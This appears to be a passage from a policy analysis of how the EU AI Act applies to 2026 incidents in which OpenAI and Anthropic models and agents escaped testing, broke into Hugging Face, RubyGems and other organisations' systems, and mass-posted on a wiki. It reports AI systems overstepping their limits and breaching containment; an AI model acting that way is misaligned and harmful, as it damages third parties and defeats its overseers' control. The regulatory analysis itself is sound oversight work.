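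On 31 July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to the Reuters text in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and left open whether they would follow up "more formally". A private briefing might satisfy the Act, which prescribes no format. The code requires specific contents, including the chain of events and the company's response. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's briefing contained them.

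The timing also makes a fine for late reporting unlikely. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both possible deadlines had passed. A company could object to a fine for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if a report was still missing after 2 August, because the failure would have continued after its power to fine began.

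### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

All of this depends on whether the Act applied to the models involved. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The breach may therefore fall under the Act's exclusion for testing before release, though that exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

The Commission has given two accounts of when the rules apply. In September it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties for advanced models apply across the whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. In October a Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market,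 as had happened with Hugging Face. The article adds that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies.

The official's reading is sensible as policy but less secure legally. The exclusion depends on whether the activity took place before the model was placed on the market, and an escape does not clearly place a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. The Commission's best argument is probably that an escape turns the test into a test in real-world conditions.

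It may be easier to show that Article 55 applied in this case, because Soares reported in July that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. If one of them was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to that model regardless of the other's status. Article 55 could also have applied to the research model if it was a later version of a released one, because the guidelines treat all versions developed from the same large pre-training run as one model. Both possibilities depend on technical facts that only OpenAI and perhaps the AI Office know. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

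The official's reading also has a practical weakness. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the Commission can require a report afterwards but cannot require a better-isolated test beforehand. Nor can it recall an unreleased model, because the model is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether signatories have kept their commitments under the code. Regulators could then clarify which measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

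This would work better than a dispute about the exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to protect their models during development and to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Commission cannot fine them merely for breaking such a promise. But if escapes in testing show that a company's security is poor in general, the models it already sells in Europe are also at risk, and Article 55 clearly covers those models.

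### What companies have reported

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026, and companies did not report them consistently:

| Incident | What happened | What is publicly known about a report |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI agents got into a platform that distributes software packages | OpenAI had filed no formal report by 18 September |
| German wiki, spring | OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant site | OpenAI had filed a report by 7 September, but the Commission would not say when |
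| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems | OpenAI told the Commission before the incident became public |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic's models broke into their systems during tests | Anthropic told the Commission before the incidents became public |

It is odd that, of the first two cases, OpenAI filed a formal report only on the wiki posts. Nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm, and they fit none of the code's incident categories well. In the other case, RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. It may also have relied on the exclusion for development, since it was still investigating how its agents had behaved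 during training.

OpenAI's report on the wiki may have been cautious, and the AI Office should welcome that. But if a company can report the milder event and omit the more disruptive one, the AI Office cannot use the number of reports to measure how often models escape. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

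### The second round of questions, in November

In mid-October, several outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports described questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. This was an investigation only in a loose sense, since The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

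The AI Office asked specifically about the incidents on 6 November. It wanted to know how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

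Virkkunen had called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October, and its members then helped write these questions for both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every time a model had breached containment, whether or not it had caused harm. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, so the AI Office had to request information that a stricter rule would have required companies to report automatically.

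The Panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. The AI Office briefed its members on enforcement, and they began to plan their work on evaluations, each of the code's four specified risks, and "socio-technical risks". The Commission's account mentions no formal alert. For now the Panel mainly contributes expertise, which may be more useful than alerts while the AI Office already knows which companies it needs to question. Panel member Yoshua Bengio helped write the safety chapter, so he knows what the chairs meant by each measure but is a less detached judge of whether the chapter works.

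The Advisory Forum, which brings together business and civil society, met on 16 November. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office updated the Forum on enforcement and on technical developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. The Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. CDT Europe is part of the organisation that had opposed how the code's drafts treated fundamental rights. Civil society has a regular place in the Forum but not in the Signatory Taskforce, though the Forum only gives advice. The agenda for its discussion groups covered AI companions and AI agents, not the code.

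By early December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations, required measures or fines under these rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and judging by its November questions, the AI Office still seems to be working out what happened. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has a point that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. If the answers show serious weaknesses, the AI Office should next evaluate the models so that it can check the companies' accounts itself.

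### Staff and the future of the code

Evaluating a model takes more staff than sending a letter. In June 2026, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people. If all of them joined on top of the June figures, the office would have 178 staff, with 78 on safety if every new hire worked there. The code's chairs had asked for 200 staff in total and 100 on safety. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but requires more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

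The Commission has shown little public interest in rewriting the rules. In September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Neither of the Commission's accounts of the November meetings mentions a revision of the code or a harmonised standard for models with systemic risk. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years. If that period runs from publication, the first review should be due by summer 2027.

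The answers to the November questions should give that review better evidence than the chairs had in 2025. The answers could show how often models escape from tests, how long companies take to notice and which safeguards fail. The AI Office could use them to write a clear rule for reporting escapes that happen before a model's release. A company could accept such a rule as a signatory even if a court later decided that the Act itself does not cover models in testing.
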